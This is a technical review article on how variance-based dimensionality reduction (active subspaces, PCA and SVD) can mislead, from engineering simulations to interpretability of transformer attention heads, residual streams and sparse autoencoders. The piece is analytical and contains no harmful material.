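Fitting the quadratic used for the fan blades takes more computation as the number of inputs grows, because it has 1,326 coefficients for 50 variables and 5,151 for 100. Some simulation programs can calculate gradients directly, but many cannot.

Yang and colleagues take gradients from a neural network. They first reduce each flow snapshot to its modes, then train the network to predict the output from the strength of each mode. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network, finds the whole gradient with at most about four times the computation of one prediction. In their tests, this was about a hundred times faster than changing the inputs one at a time, and the two methods gave practically identical gradients.

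That agreement shows that the network's slopes were calculated correctly, but not that they match the simulation's. A surrogate can have accurate outputs and inaccurate slopes. For example, if the simulation returns f(x) and the surrogate returns f(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the surrogate's output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by 1. The first step also selects modes by their energy, so it drops weak modes before they reach the network, even if they strongly affect the output.

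Another option is to fit a Gaussian process, a surrogate that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and include that uncertainty when estimating the active subspace. According to *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026), these uncertainty estimates can be hard to calibrate with many inputs. The active subspace method requires continuous inputs, so it can't handle a choice such as steel or titanium, whatever the source of the gradients.

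### What an average can hide

The matrix C is an average over all inputs, so the leading direction may be wrong for a particular design. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, demonstrate this with

f = exp(0.7x₁²x₂ + 0.3x₂)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Near (0, 0), x₁ has almost no effect. Near (1, 1), the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1.4 to 1. Over the whole range, x₂ is slightly more important, with a score of 1 compared with 0.94 for x₁. But when Zou and Lewis divided the range into 10,000 small squares, x₁ was more important in 2,187 of them.

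One proposal is to calculate an active subspace for each small region and measure its distance from the overall one. This shows where the overall result is reliable, but it requires many more gradients. A two-input example used 100,000 gradients.

Random sampling can also miss a small but critical region. If the output changes sharply in only 0.1% of the input range, there is a 61% chance that 500 random gradients will all fall outside it. Constantine and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Zou and Lewis note that it matters most for safety-critical systems such as nuclear reactors.

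### Combinations that nobody can name

In the fan study, the leading directions happened to correspond largely to camber. Other directions may have no physical meaning, as can happen with principal components. *AeroVR* partly solves this problem by letting users pick a point on the plot and see the corresponding blade in virtual reality.

Analysts can also convert the directions back into a ranking of inputs with the activity score:

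αᵢ = Σ λⱼwᵢⱼ²

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of input i in direction j. If the sum includes all the directions, it equals the mean squared slope for input i, which the analyst could have calculated without finding any directions. The ranking is easier to read, but it no longer shows which inputs act together.

Correlated inputs make a direction harder to interpret. In the earlier road example, a model had weights of 3 and −2 on the readings of two nearly identical thermometers. The active subspace method would correctly find the direction (3, −2), which describes the model's formula. But along that direction one reading rises while the other falls, which hardly ever happens on a real road. Palar and colleagues therefore consider the standard method most suitable for independent inputs. Correlation is less of a problem in design studies, where engineers can choose each input independently.

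### Functions with no leading direction

Some functions have no small set of influential directions. If 25 independent inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the output is

f = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₅²

then C has 4/3 in every diagonal position and 0 elsewhere. All 25 eigenvalues are equal, so there is no gap at which to stop. Keeping two inputs would explain only 2 / 25 = 8% of the variance in the output.

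Yet the function is simple, since it depends only on the distance from the centre. The method misses this distance because it can find only weighted sums of the inputs. A plot of the output against any two directions would show the failure, because designs at nearly the same position would have widely different outputs.

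## Small transformers simplified by singular value decomposition

The active subspace method ranks directions by their effect on the output. Researchers who study language models often rank them by variance instead, because they want to see what a network's activations contain and the directions with the most variance are the easiest to plot. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network that keeps only these directions still behaves like the original. The simplified network matched the original almost perfectly on inputs similar to the training data, but often behaved differently on less familiar inputs.

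### Keys and queries

A transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and predicts the next one. If the text so far is `{ ( [ ]` and the next token is a closing bracket, it must be `)`, because the round bracket is the most recent one still open. To predict this, the network needs information from an earlier position, which its attention heads supply.

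A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the key of an earlier token determine how much attention the earlier token receives. The value is the information that the earlier token then contributes. If q is the current query, kᵢ the key of token i and d the number of entries in each, the attention weight of token i is

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

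The weights add up to 1. The product q·kᵢ, called the score, is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that this single number does not show how the two tokens interact. A high score might come from the type of bracket, its depth or its position. Researchers therefore look for a few directions in the keys and queries that they can plot and name.

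### Putting the reduced vectors back

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a common way to find such directions. It takes a table X, here with one row for each key or query, and writes it as

X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions. S contains the singular values in decreasing order, and the square of each one is the sum of the squared components of the rows of X along its direction. If every column of X has a mean of zero, these directions are the principal components. Keeping only the first r columns of V, written Vᵣ, replaces each row x with xVᵣVᵣᵀ. No other choice of r directions gives a smaller total squared error.

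Friedman and colleagues use the reduction as follows:

1. Run the trained model on 1,000 training sequences and collect a head's keys and queries.
2. Apply SVD and keep the first r directions.
3. For any new sequence, compute the keys and queries as usual, then project them onto these directions.
4. Calculate the attention weights from the projected vectors and let the rest of the model finish the computation unchanged.

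The projected vectors have as many entries as before, so they fit back into the model, but they vary in only r directions. The simplified model is still a complete network that can make predictions for any input, so its fidelity is easy to test.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each key has two entries. The first is 3 for an opening bracket and −3 for a closing one. The second is 1 for an inner bracket and −1 for an outer one. All four combinations are equally common, so we can use one key of each kind. The singular values are then 6 and 2, and the first direction captures 36 / (36 + 4) = 90% of the variance. The query (3, 2) looks up the inner opening bracket. Without the division by √d, the scores and weights are as follows.

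| Earlier token | Key | Score, both directions | Weight | Score, first direction only | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner opening | (3, 1) | 11 | 98% | 9 | 50% |
| Outer opening | (3, −1) | 7 | 2% | 9 | 50% |
| Inner closing | (−3, 1) | −7 | 0% | −9 | 0% |
| Outer closing | (−3, −1) | −11 | 0% | −9 | 0% |

The reduction keeps 90% of the variance, but the head no longer distinguishes between the two opening brackets. But when a sequence has only one opening bracket, that bracket receives nearly all the attention both before and after the reduction. If nearly all the test sequences are like this, the reduced model will look almost perfect.

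The example also shows that SVD does not minimise the error in attention. *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which uses PCA to speed up attention, shows that the error in a score is at most the length of the query times the error in the key. PCA minimises the total squared error in the keys, so it minimises this upper limit rather than the error in the scores themselves. The paper acknowledges that another projection might approximate the scores better. The exponential function in the attention formula then magnifies small errors in the scores, because a difference of 4 between two scores makes one weight about 55 times the other.

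### Two measures of fidelity

Friedman and colleagues compare the simplified and original models in two ways. The first is the divergence between their attention patterns. A standard measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two sets of weights, a and b, with their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ aᵢ log₂(aᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ bᵢ log₂(bᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For the example above, with weights of 98% and 2% before the reduction and 50% each afterwards, it is about 0.26.

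The second measure is agreement, the share of cases in which both models make the same final prediction. The two measures can differ because a head may attend to the wrong bracket without changing the prediction if that bracket has the right type. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the error. The attention measure is therefore better for checking whether an explanation of one head is right, and agreement is better for checking whether the simplified model can replace the original.

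### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

In the main experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on properly nested bracket sequences with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. Depth is the number of brackets open at once, so `{ ( [ ] ) }` has a depth of 3. The task suits this kind of test because the researchers know the rule behind the data and can control how the test sequences differ from the training ones.

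Some test sequences had structures seen in training, some had new structures, and others were nested more deeply than any training sequence. A structure is the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so `{ ( ) }` and `[ < > ]` have the same structure.

With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. Guessing among 20 types of closing bracket would be right only 5% of the time, so the weak baseline that was a problem in the recipe study is hardly a concern here. But on new structures, the simplified model deviated considerably from the original. The original handled these sequences almost perfectly, so nearly every disagreement was an error that the reduction introduced.

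An analyst who checked the four dimensions only on familiar structures would have good reason to trust them. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that the original network relies on patterns from its training data and will fail on new ones, when this is true only of the simplified model.

### When the simpler model does better

Simplification can also make a model look more capable than it is. In a separate test, Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention weights with one-hot attention, which gives a weight of 1 to the token with the highest score and 0 to all the others. Each position then draws on exactly one earlier token, which makes a head much easier to describe, although the number of dimensions stays the same. On deeply nested sequences, the model with one-hot attention did slightly better than the original.

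The attention formula suggests a reason. Suppose the correct bracket always scores 4 points more than each of the other open brackets. At a depth of 10 there are nine others, and the correct bracket receives 1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁴) = 86% of the attention. At a depth of 30 its share falls to 65%, and the rest brings in information about 29 wrong brackets. One-hot attention gives the correct bracket 100% in both cases. This removes errors caused by spreading attention too thinly, but not errors where a wrong bracket has the highest score.

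The explanation that each position looks up one bracket is therefore close to the rule the model should follow, but it omits the weakness that causes some of the model's errors. Someone who relied on it would expect the model to handle deeper nesting than it can. The simplified model's higher accuracy does not show that it is faithful to the original, because the two disagree whenever it is right and the original is wrong.

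*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found effects in both directions in a study of 270 small transformers. The researchers trained the models, which had one to three layers, to judge whether sequences of up to 40 round brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. The researchers then tested the models on sequences such as `) (`, which satisfy only the first rule.

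They drastically simplified the models by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. A projection that kept no directions would do the same, since every score would then be 0. On sequences like those in training, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Because all the original models were at least 99% accurate, the simplified and original versions must still have agreed on more than 97% of these sequences. The same change had large effects on the unfamiliar sequences, and these correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effects on familiar ones.

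Removing the attention patterns of heads that focused on brackets violating the nesting rule made models worse at applying that rule, but removing those of another type, which the researchers call sign-matching heads, made models better at it. The researchers suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

Even so, attention patterns observed only on familiar data helped to predict which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sequences. Models with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. An observation can therefore help to predict behavior even if it does not identify the cause. However, this prediction relied on comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, which someone with a single model cannot do.

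### From Java to other programming languages

Bracket sequences are artificial, so Friedman and colleagues also trained a transformer to complete Java code. They tested it on other programming languages, which share much with Java, such as brackets, indentation and recurring variable names, but differ in vocabulary and grammar.

The largest loss was on words that had already appeared in the program. Models often complete such words with an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. If a program defines a variable called `totalPrice` and later contains `totalP`, the head can attend to the earlier occurrence and predict `r`. When the researchers simplified this one head, agreement on repeated words was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the unseen languages.

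The simplified model thus disagreed with the original on a quarter of these predictions in Java, the training language, and on 39% in the worst of the other languages. A check on Java alone would have revealed a problem but understated the highest disagreement rate by more than a third.

Part of the gap may arise because a model is usually less certain about unfamiliar text, and uncertain predictions are easier to change. If its two best candidates for the next token have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a tiny error in attention can reverse their order, but the same error would not do so at 95% and 5%. Comparing agreement on predictions that the original model made with similar confidence could separate this effect from the loss of features that only the other languages need.

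The gap does not always appear. Friedman and colleagues found none on one way of dividing SCAN, a dataset in which models translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, into training and test sets. A simplified model is less trustworthy on out-of-distribution inputs, but how much less depends on what those inputs require.

### Why small directions can matter

A direction in a network's activations can have little variance but a large effect, as can an input of a simulation. If one feature varies between −3 and 3 and another between −0.3 and 0.3, the next layer can give the second a weight ten times as large, so that both affect the output equally.

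Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show that this happens in trained networks. They gave a simple network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report two features equally often. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, so changing any one of the four changed the answer. The network learned both features perfectly, even on new data.

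A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. An analyst who keeps only enough components to explain 95% of the variance could therefore lose the hard feature entirely.

In the 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the leading principal components and had the network predict from these. With two components, it still predicted the easy feature perfectly, but it predicted the hard feature no better than chance until they kept at least four. When they instead removed the leading components, the network could predict the hard feature for longer than the easy one. In plots of networks trained with one to four easy features, the hard feature moved back one component for each easy feature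 added, from the third component to the sixth.

The network used the hard feature despite its low variance. The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations with and without the feature and added it to the activations for other inputs. They could reverse the network's answer for the hard feature without affecting its answer for the easy one, and this took a smaller change than reversing the easy answer did.

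The researchers found two main reasons why easy features explain more variance than hard ones. First, the network learns easy features earlier, and these keep their advantage. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Second, a complicated feature can be computed in several ways, so its variance tends to be spread over more directions. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though the network learned both perfectly.

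Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may explain the results on brackets. Familiar structures might need only easy features, which remain after reduction to four dimensions, while new structures need subtler ones. Depth is one possible example. Every bracket raises or lowers the depth by one, so a token's position alone determines whether its depth is odd or even, but telling a depth of 3 from a depth of 5 requires counting. A reduction that kept only the odd–even distinction would work only if no two open brackets had depths that were both odd or both even.

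This remains a hypothesis because the two experiments differ. PCA lost the hard feature on ordinary test data in the network with two features, whereas SVD lost almost nothing on familiar structures in the bracket models. The same explanation applies only if the bracket models compute features that their training data seldom require. One could test this directly by adding back the dropped directions one at a time, finding which ones restore agreement on new structures, and checking what those directions represent.

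The bias towards easy features isn't universal. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, some common training algorithms eventually produced networks that slightly favoured the hard feature. In one experiment on images, a type of network called a ResNet represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

### Would wider data close the gap?

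Friedman and colleagues fitted the SVD only to training sequences. If the 1,000 sequences had included new structures and deeper nesting, the SVD might have kept the directions the model uses to process them. Including such sequences should help when a direction varies little in familiar sequences but a lot in unfamiliar ones.

More representative data would help much less with a direction that varies little across all inputs. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the hard feature was odd and even equally often, so the data already represented both values equally, yet the feature still needed more components than the easy one. Keeping more directions is more reliable, but each added direction makes the simplified model harder to interpret.

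One reason to explain a model is to predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has thought of. If an analyst adds deeper nesting to the fitting data, good agreement on deep nesting no longer indicates how the simplified model will handle other unfamiliar inputs. To test that, the analyst would have to hold back another kind of unfamiliar input.

Results from larger models suggest that the choice of data matters less for ordinary text. Singhania and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to explain 90% of the variance in the keys was consistent across three English datasets. In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) gained at most 5.4% by fitting a related reduction to data from the target task. But the directions themselves could still differ between datasets that need the same number of them, and three collections of English prose differ less from one another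 than Java does from another programming language.

Another remedy is to choose directions by what they do instead of how much they vary. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the analyst first names a feature, such as the depth of a bracket. The method then compares query–key pairs in which the feature matches with pairs in which it doesn't, while holding other features constant:

ΔC = mean[q kᵀ | match] − mean[q kᵀ | no match]

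Applying SVD to ΔC gives the directions in which a match on this feature raises the score.

In the earlier example, suppose half of the queries are (3, 2), which match inner brackets, and half are (3, −2), which match outer ones. For pairs that match in depth, mean[q kᵀ] is [[0, 0], [0, 2]], because the first entries of the keys for opening and closing brackets cancel out. For the other pairs, it is [[0, 0], [0, −2]]. The difference is [[0, 0], [0, 4]], so the method keeps the second direction and drops the first, the opposite of what SVD did with the keys alone.

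Lee and colleagues trained small attention heads on artificial data with two known features and recovered the directions of both. Swapping two tokens' coordinates in these directions moved attention from one token to the other, while swapping them in random directions had a much smaller effect. The method became less reliable when a head had too few dimensions to represent both features separately. Its main limitation is that the analyst has to think of the feature first, as with the named attributes in image explanations.

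### Small models, one component at a time

Friedman and colleagues used small models because they could not define exactly what counted as a new structure in larger ones. They simplified one component at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged. Both choices make the results easier to interpret, but they also limit how far the results generalise.

Testing one component at a time probably makes simplification look safer than it is. If two attention heads do the same job, reducing either one may change nothing, but reducing both could ruin the prediction. A full explanation of a model would have to simplify all its components, and nobody can calculate from separate tests how well that version would agree with the original model. Errors in an early layer also change the inputs to later layers, which may then fall outside the distribution used to fit those layers' reductions.

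The small size of the models could bias the results either way. A large model may have more spare heads to make up for a damaged one, but it may also have more features competing for the leading directions. At least one earlier result suggests that the problem also occurs in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reduced the keys and queries of certain heads in a 70-billion-parameter model to three dimensions. The reduction worked without loss for multiple-choice answers labelled A to D, but only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters.

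The leading directions can still be useful. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue that much can be learned from a network's activations, even though analysis methods favour some features over others. If changing a direction changes the model's answers as expected, that direction plays a part in the computation, even if the analyst has missed others. Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence that it plays no part, because the reduction may have removed it.

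Differences between a simplified model and the original matter most when someone searches the simplified model for signs of danger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, argues that if researchers found no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, they could conclude only that it has none they could detect. That would fall far short of showing that the original is safe.

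## Large language models and their high-variance directions

The bracket models kept nearly all their behaviour on familiar inputs after SVD reduced an attention head's keys and queries to a few directions. But in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a reduction that keeps 99% of the variance ruins predictions even on ordinary text. A few extreme activations probably cause much of this damage, and they also make explained variance a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour a reduction keeps.

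Most of this research concerns the residual stream, the per-token vector that every layer of a transformer adds to. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Plotting, finding and altering directions

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Researchers still plot activations this way. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) averaged a model's activations before applying PCA, because differences between individual games would have hidden the round-by-round pattern. The first four components explained about 64% of the variance when the model reasoned little and 61% when it reasoned more.

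PCA can also help find meaningful directions. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) recommends it as a starting point because high-variance directions often correlate with coherent features that people can then test. Sometimes the feature is trivial. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), the first principal component of the differences between pairs of words in Gemma-2-2B's first layer mainly encoded how much the words' last tokens differed in length.

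A plot can also fail to show a signal. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some property, could identify which dataset an item came from. But the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, used PCA to alter activations as well. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream at 64 points, two in each layer, and found the first two components of all these vectors together. They then laid a grid over the plane of these components, typically of ten by ten points, and turned each grid point z back into a full activation:

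x = zVᵀ + μ

Here V contains the two components and μ is the mean activation. They replaced the model's activation at a chosen layer with x and ran the remaining layers. They describe the path of activations through the layers as curved and self-correcting, and say the lower layers tend to return it to its usual course.

However, each altered activation has the average value in the other 4,094 directions, which probably never happens with real text. The model may therefore be reacting to an out-of-distribution activation rather than to its position on the plane. Adding a step along a component to the original activation would leave its values in the other directions unchanged.

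### What GPT-2 loses

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, measured what happens to a model's predictions when it has to work with reduced activations. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−mean of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

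After layer 3 of GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance. Salfati describes the effect of keeping only these two as catastrophic, but the published results only cover keeping eight or more dimensions.

| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

With eight dimensions, the model's perplexity rises from 47 to 3,441, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. Even with enough dimensions to keep 99.9% of the variance, perplexity is three times the original. Perplexity measures accuracy rather than fidelity to the original model, but the rise to 3,441 is possible only if the predictions have changed drastically.

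The figures cover blocks 3 to 8. If Salfati reduced the activations at each of these blocks, the errors accumulated, and a single reduction would do less harm. A related experiment suggests that errors can accumulate quickly. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear formula raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changed the inputs to later blocks, so the formulas fitted to the original inputs became less accurate. The experiments on small transformers did not test for this accumulation, because they simplified only one component at a time.

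### Variance times sensitivity

Salfati proposes that the importance of a direction d is

importance(d) = variance(d) × sensitivity(d)

where sensitivity is how much the output changes when the activation moves a fixed distance along d. PCA considers only the variance, which is why it failed for the simulation whose output depended on its low-variance input.

To measure sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each principal component, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length, and recorded the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions. With equal sensitivities, the formula multiplies every variance by the same constant, so PCA would rank the directions correctly and the few with high variance would have nearly all the importance. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly and no direction is safe to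 discard. This doesn't follow from the formula, though the perplexities support it.

One likely reason is that the formula multiplies two averages. A direction may vary greatly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest, so predictions for the rest depend on other directions.

Salfati also compared two sets of 128 directions in the output of Mistral's block 15. One set was the leading principal components. The other came from canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions whose values correlate most strongly with the output of the final block. The sets overlapped by 4%, and two random sets of 128 directions out of 4,096 would overlap by about 3% (128 / 4,096), so the two are practically unrelated.

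Some of this difference comes from the methods themselves. Canonical correlation puts all directions on the same scale, so a weak signal that passes unchanged through the later layers can rank above a strong one. A high correlation with the final block also doesn't show that the signal affects the next token. The directions from canonical correlation predicted the final block's output with an R² 23% higher than that of the principal components. If that is a relative difference, the principal components are still useful, with about 81% of the R² of the canonical correlation directions.

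### A few extreme activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) explains why so few directions hold so much variance. Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few token positions, often the first. These tokens attract attention from other tokens because attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its weight where it has little effect on the head's output.

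A single token with an extreme value can determine the first component in PCA. In an example with 101 tokens and two directions, one token has the value 100 in the first direction and all the others have 0. In the second direction, that token has 0, while 50 of the others have +1 and 50 have −1. The variances are about 98 and 1, so the first component explains 99% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only this component, the 100 ordinary tokens become indistinguishable.

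Real models are much like this. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have very large activations. The table shows how much variance the first component explains at different points in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and in three versions of it with random weights.

| Activations | Trained model | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
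| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The share is above 90% in each of layers 3 to 7. Since the untrained models had the same architecture and received the same text, the dominant component must come from training.

The first component contains very little information about the text. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, its correlation with the length of the activation vector is above 0.999. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers on GPT-2's activations for four tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review. Average accuracy was 80.02% with the full activations, 80.04% without the first component and 38.19% with that component alone.

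Yet the models depend on the first component, since their loss rose sharply when the researchers fixed it at its average value. The table converts the researchers' loss figures into perplexity.

| Model | Variance in first component | Original perplexity | Component fixed at its average | Fixed at its average for each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 51 | 113 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 13 | 100 | 13 |
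| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 13 | 4,643 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 16 | 22 | 16 |

Fixing a random direction hardly changed any of these perplexities, whereas the direction with the most variance is essential to these models. The slogan "variance is not importance" therefore goes too far. But in three of the four models, replacing the component along this direction with a value that depends only on the token's position in the text works just as well. A plot of this component mostly shows the model's internal bookkeeping.

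Leaving out the first token reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Anyone reporting explained variance for a language model should therefore state which tokens they included and whether they rescaled them.

### Sparse autoencoders and PCA

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary of learned directions:

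x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The dᵢ are the dictionary entries, b is a constant vector, and at most k of the coefficients zᵢ are nonzero. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize the squared error in reconstructing the activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an ordinary autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder and a short list of coefficients does the same job as PCA. A sparse autoencoder gives each token a short description, but it need not reduce the number of dimensions, because its dictionary can have more entries than the activation has dimensions.

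The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained for Llama-3.1-8B turn 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active for each token. They compared the autoencoders with two versions of PCA that also use 64 coefficients. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest values for each token. The table gives the share of the variance outside the first component that each method leaves unexplained.

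| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The autoencoder clearly reconstructs the activations better, but its description of each token is longer. With fixed PCA, the description is just 64 coefficients. The autoencoder also uses 64, but one has to know which of the 16,384 dictionary entries they belong to, which takes about 600 more bits per token. If each coefficient takes 16 bits, this makes the description almost 60% longer. The dictionary also contains 67 million numbers, compared with about 262,000 for the 64 PCA components, and someone who wants to name every feature has 16,384 to name instead of 64.

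Adaptive PCA makes the comparison fairer because, like the autoencoder, it chooses 64 directions for each token. This closes about a quarter of the gap for Llama and nearly half for GPT-2. The rest of the gap comes from the autoencoder's larger dictionary and from directions learned for sparse descriptions. PCA has one advantage, because it gets the first component in addition to its 64, while the autoencoder has to reconstruct that component with its own coefficients. The evaluation used activations from the training data, but this matters little, since the autoencoder's figure for Llama was 0.26 on new text.

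For Llama, fixed PCA leaves only 2.3% of the total variance unexplained, and the autoencoder leaves 0.8%. Both figures look excellent because the first component holds most of the variance and is easy to reconstruct. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The dominant component also causes problems inside the autoencoder. When the researchers retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in the new one, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

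This happens because an autoencoder can build one direction out of many combinations of entries. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0). The entries (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to it, as do countless other pairs in a space with more dimensions. Removing the first entry leaves (0.5, −0.87), which has a large error at right angles to the original direction. The first entry therefore looks very important, but mainly because it was cancelling out part of the second. In GPT-2, removing only the right-angled parts of the top 50 features did 97.5% as much damage as removing the features completely.

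Delisle and Tan used PCA to remedy this, removing the first component before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the output. The share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 5.5% to 73%. For Qwen, the unexplained variance outside the first component also fell by a third. PCA describes a single dominant direction well, so the autoencoder can use its dictionary for the rest.

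### PCA within clusters

PCA also works better on a narrow set of inputs. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), only 14 of 768 components were needed to explain 90% of the variance when GPT-2 was given controlled prompts about time, and 33 for prompts about geography. In Mistral 7B, PCA plots show the days of the week and the months arranged in rings, and moving an activation around the ring changes which day or month the model predicts. A ring needs at least two dimensions, so a single dictionary direction cannot represent it.

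For ordinary text, one can cluster the activations and then apply PCA within each cluster. Dalili and Mahdavi divided 120,000 GPT-2 activations into 256 clusters and kept 16 components per cluster. On new activations, this local PCA explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for global PCA with 256 components.

Local PCA could combine up to 16 clusters to reconstruct a single activation, and 16 clusters with 16 components each give up to 256 directions. The number of coefficients may therefore have been about the same in both cases, so the result doesn't show that 16 directions work better than 256. Local PCA could also draw on 256 × 16 = 4,096 directions in total, in a space with only 768 dimensions. Like the autoencoder, it has the advantage that it can use different directions for different tokens.

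The 74.5% also seems to contradict Salfati, who found that 256 dimensions hold 99.9% of the variance in the same model. The two studies used different layers and texts, but their results probably differ mainly because they treated the extreme activations differently. Delisle and Tan's figures support this explanation. In GPT-2, the first 65 components explain about 98% of the total variance but only 46% of the variance outside the first component.

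*From Directions to Regions* (2026) develops the local approach into a statistical model. Each region of the activation space has its own centre and a few directions, and the method can handle thousands of regions. An explanation can then use both the region an activation belongs to and its position within that region. The reader has many more directions to interpret than with ordinary PCA, but each applies only to a group of similar inputs.

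### Results on benchmarks

Better reconstruction has not made sparse autoencoders better at every task. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Logistic regression and asking a language model were both better than the autoencoder at detecting a concept, and prompting and fine-tuning were both better than it at steering, or getting the model to include a concept in its answers.

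PCA also ranked behind most methods in Wu and colleagues' tests of detection and steering. This is unsurprising because the best methods learn from examples labelled with the concept, and PCA does not use the labels.

PCA did better in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, where it outperformed sparse autoencoders in several localisation tests. These tests measure how well a method finds the part of a model's activations that contains a particular variable, by swapping the candidate part between two inputs. PCA's components can therefore be useful even when their order by variance is a poor guide to which ones matter.

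Peng and colleagues argue that such benchmarks do not test the main use of sparse autoencoders, which is to discover concepts nobody had thought of. An analyst can train a probe only for a concept they already have in mind. PCA does not require a known concept either, but it gives the analyst far fewer candidates.

### Reconstruction, prediction and intervention

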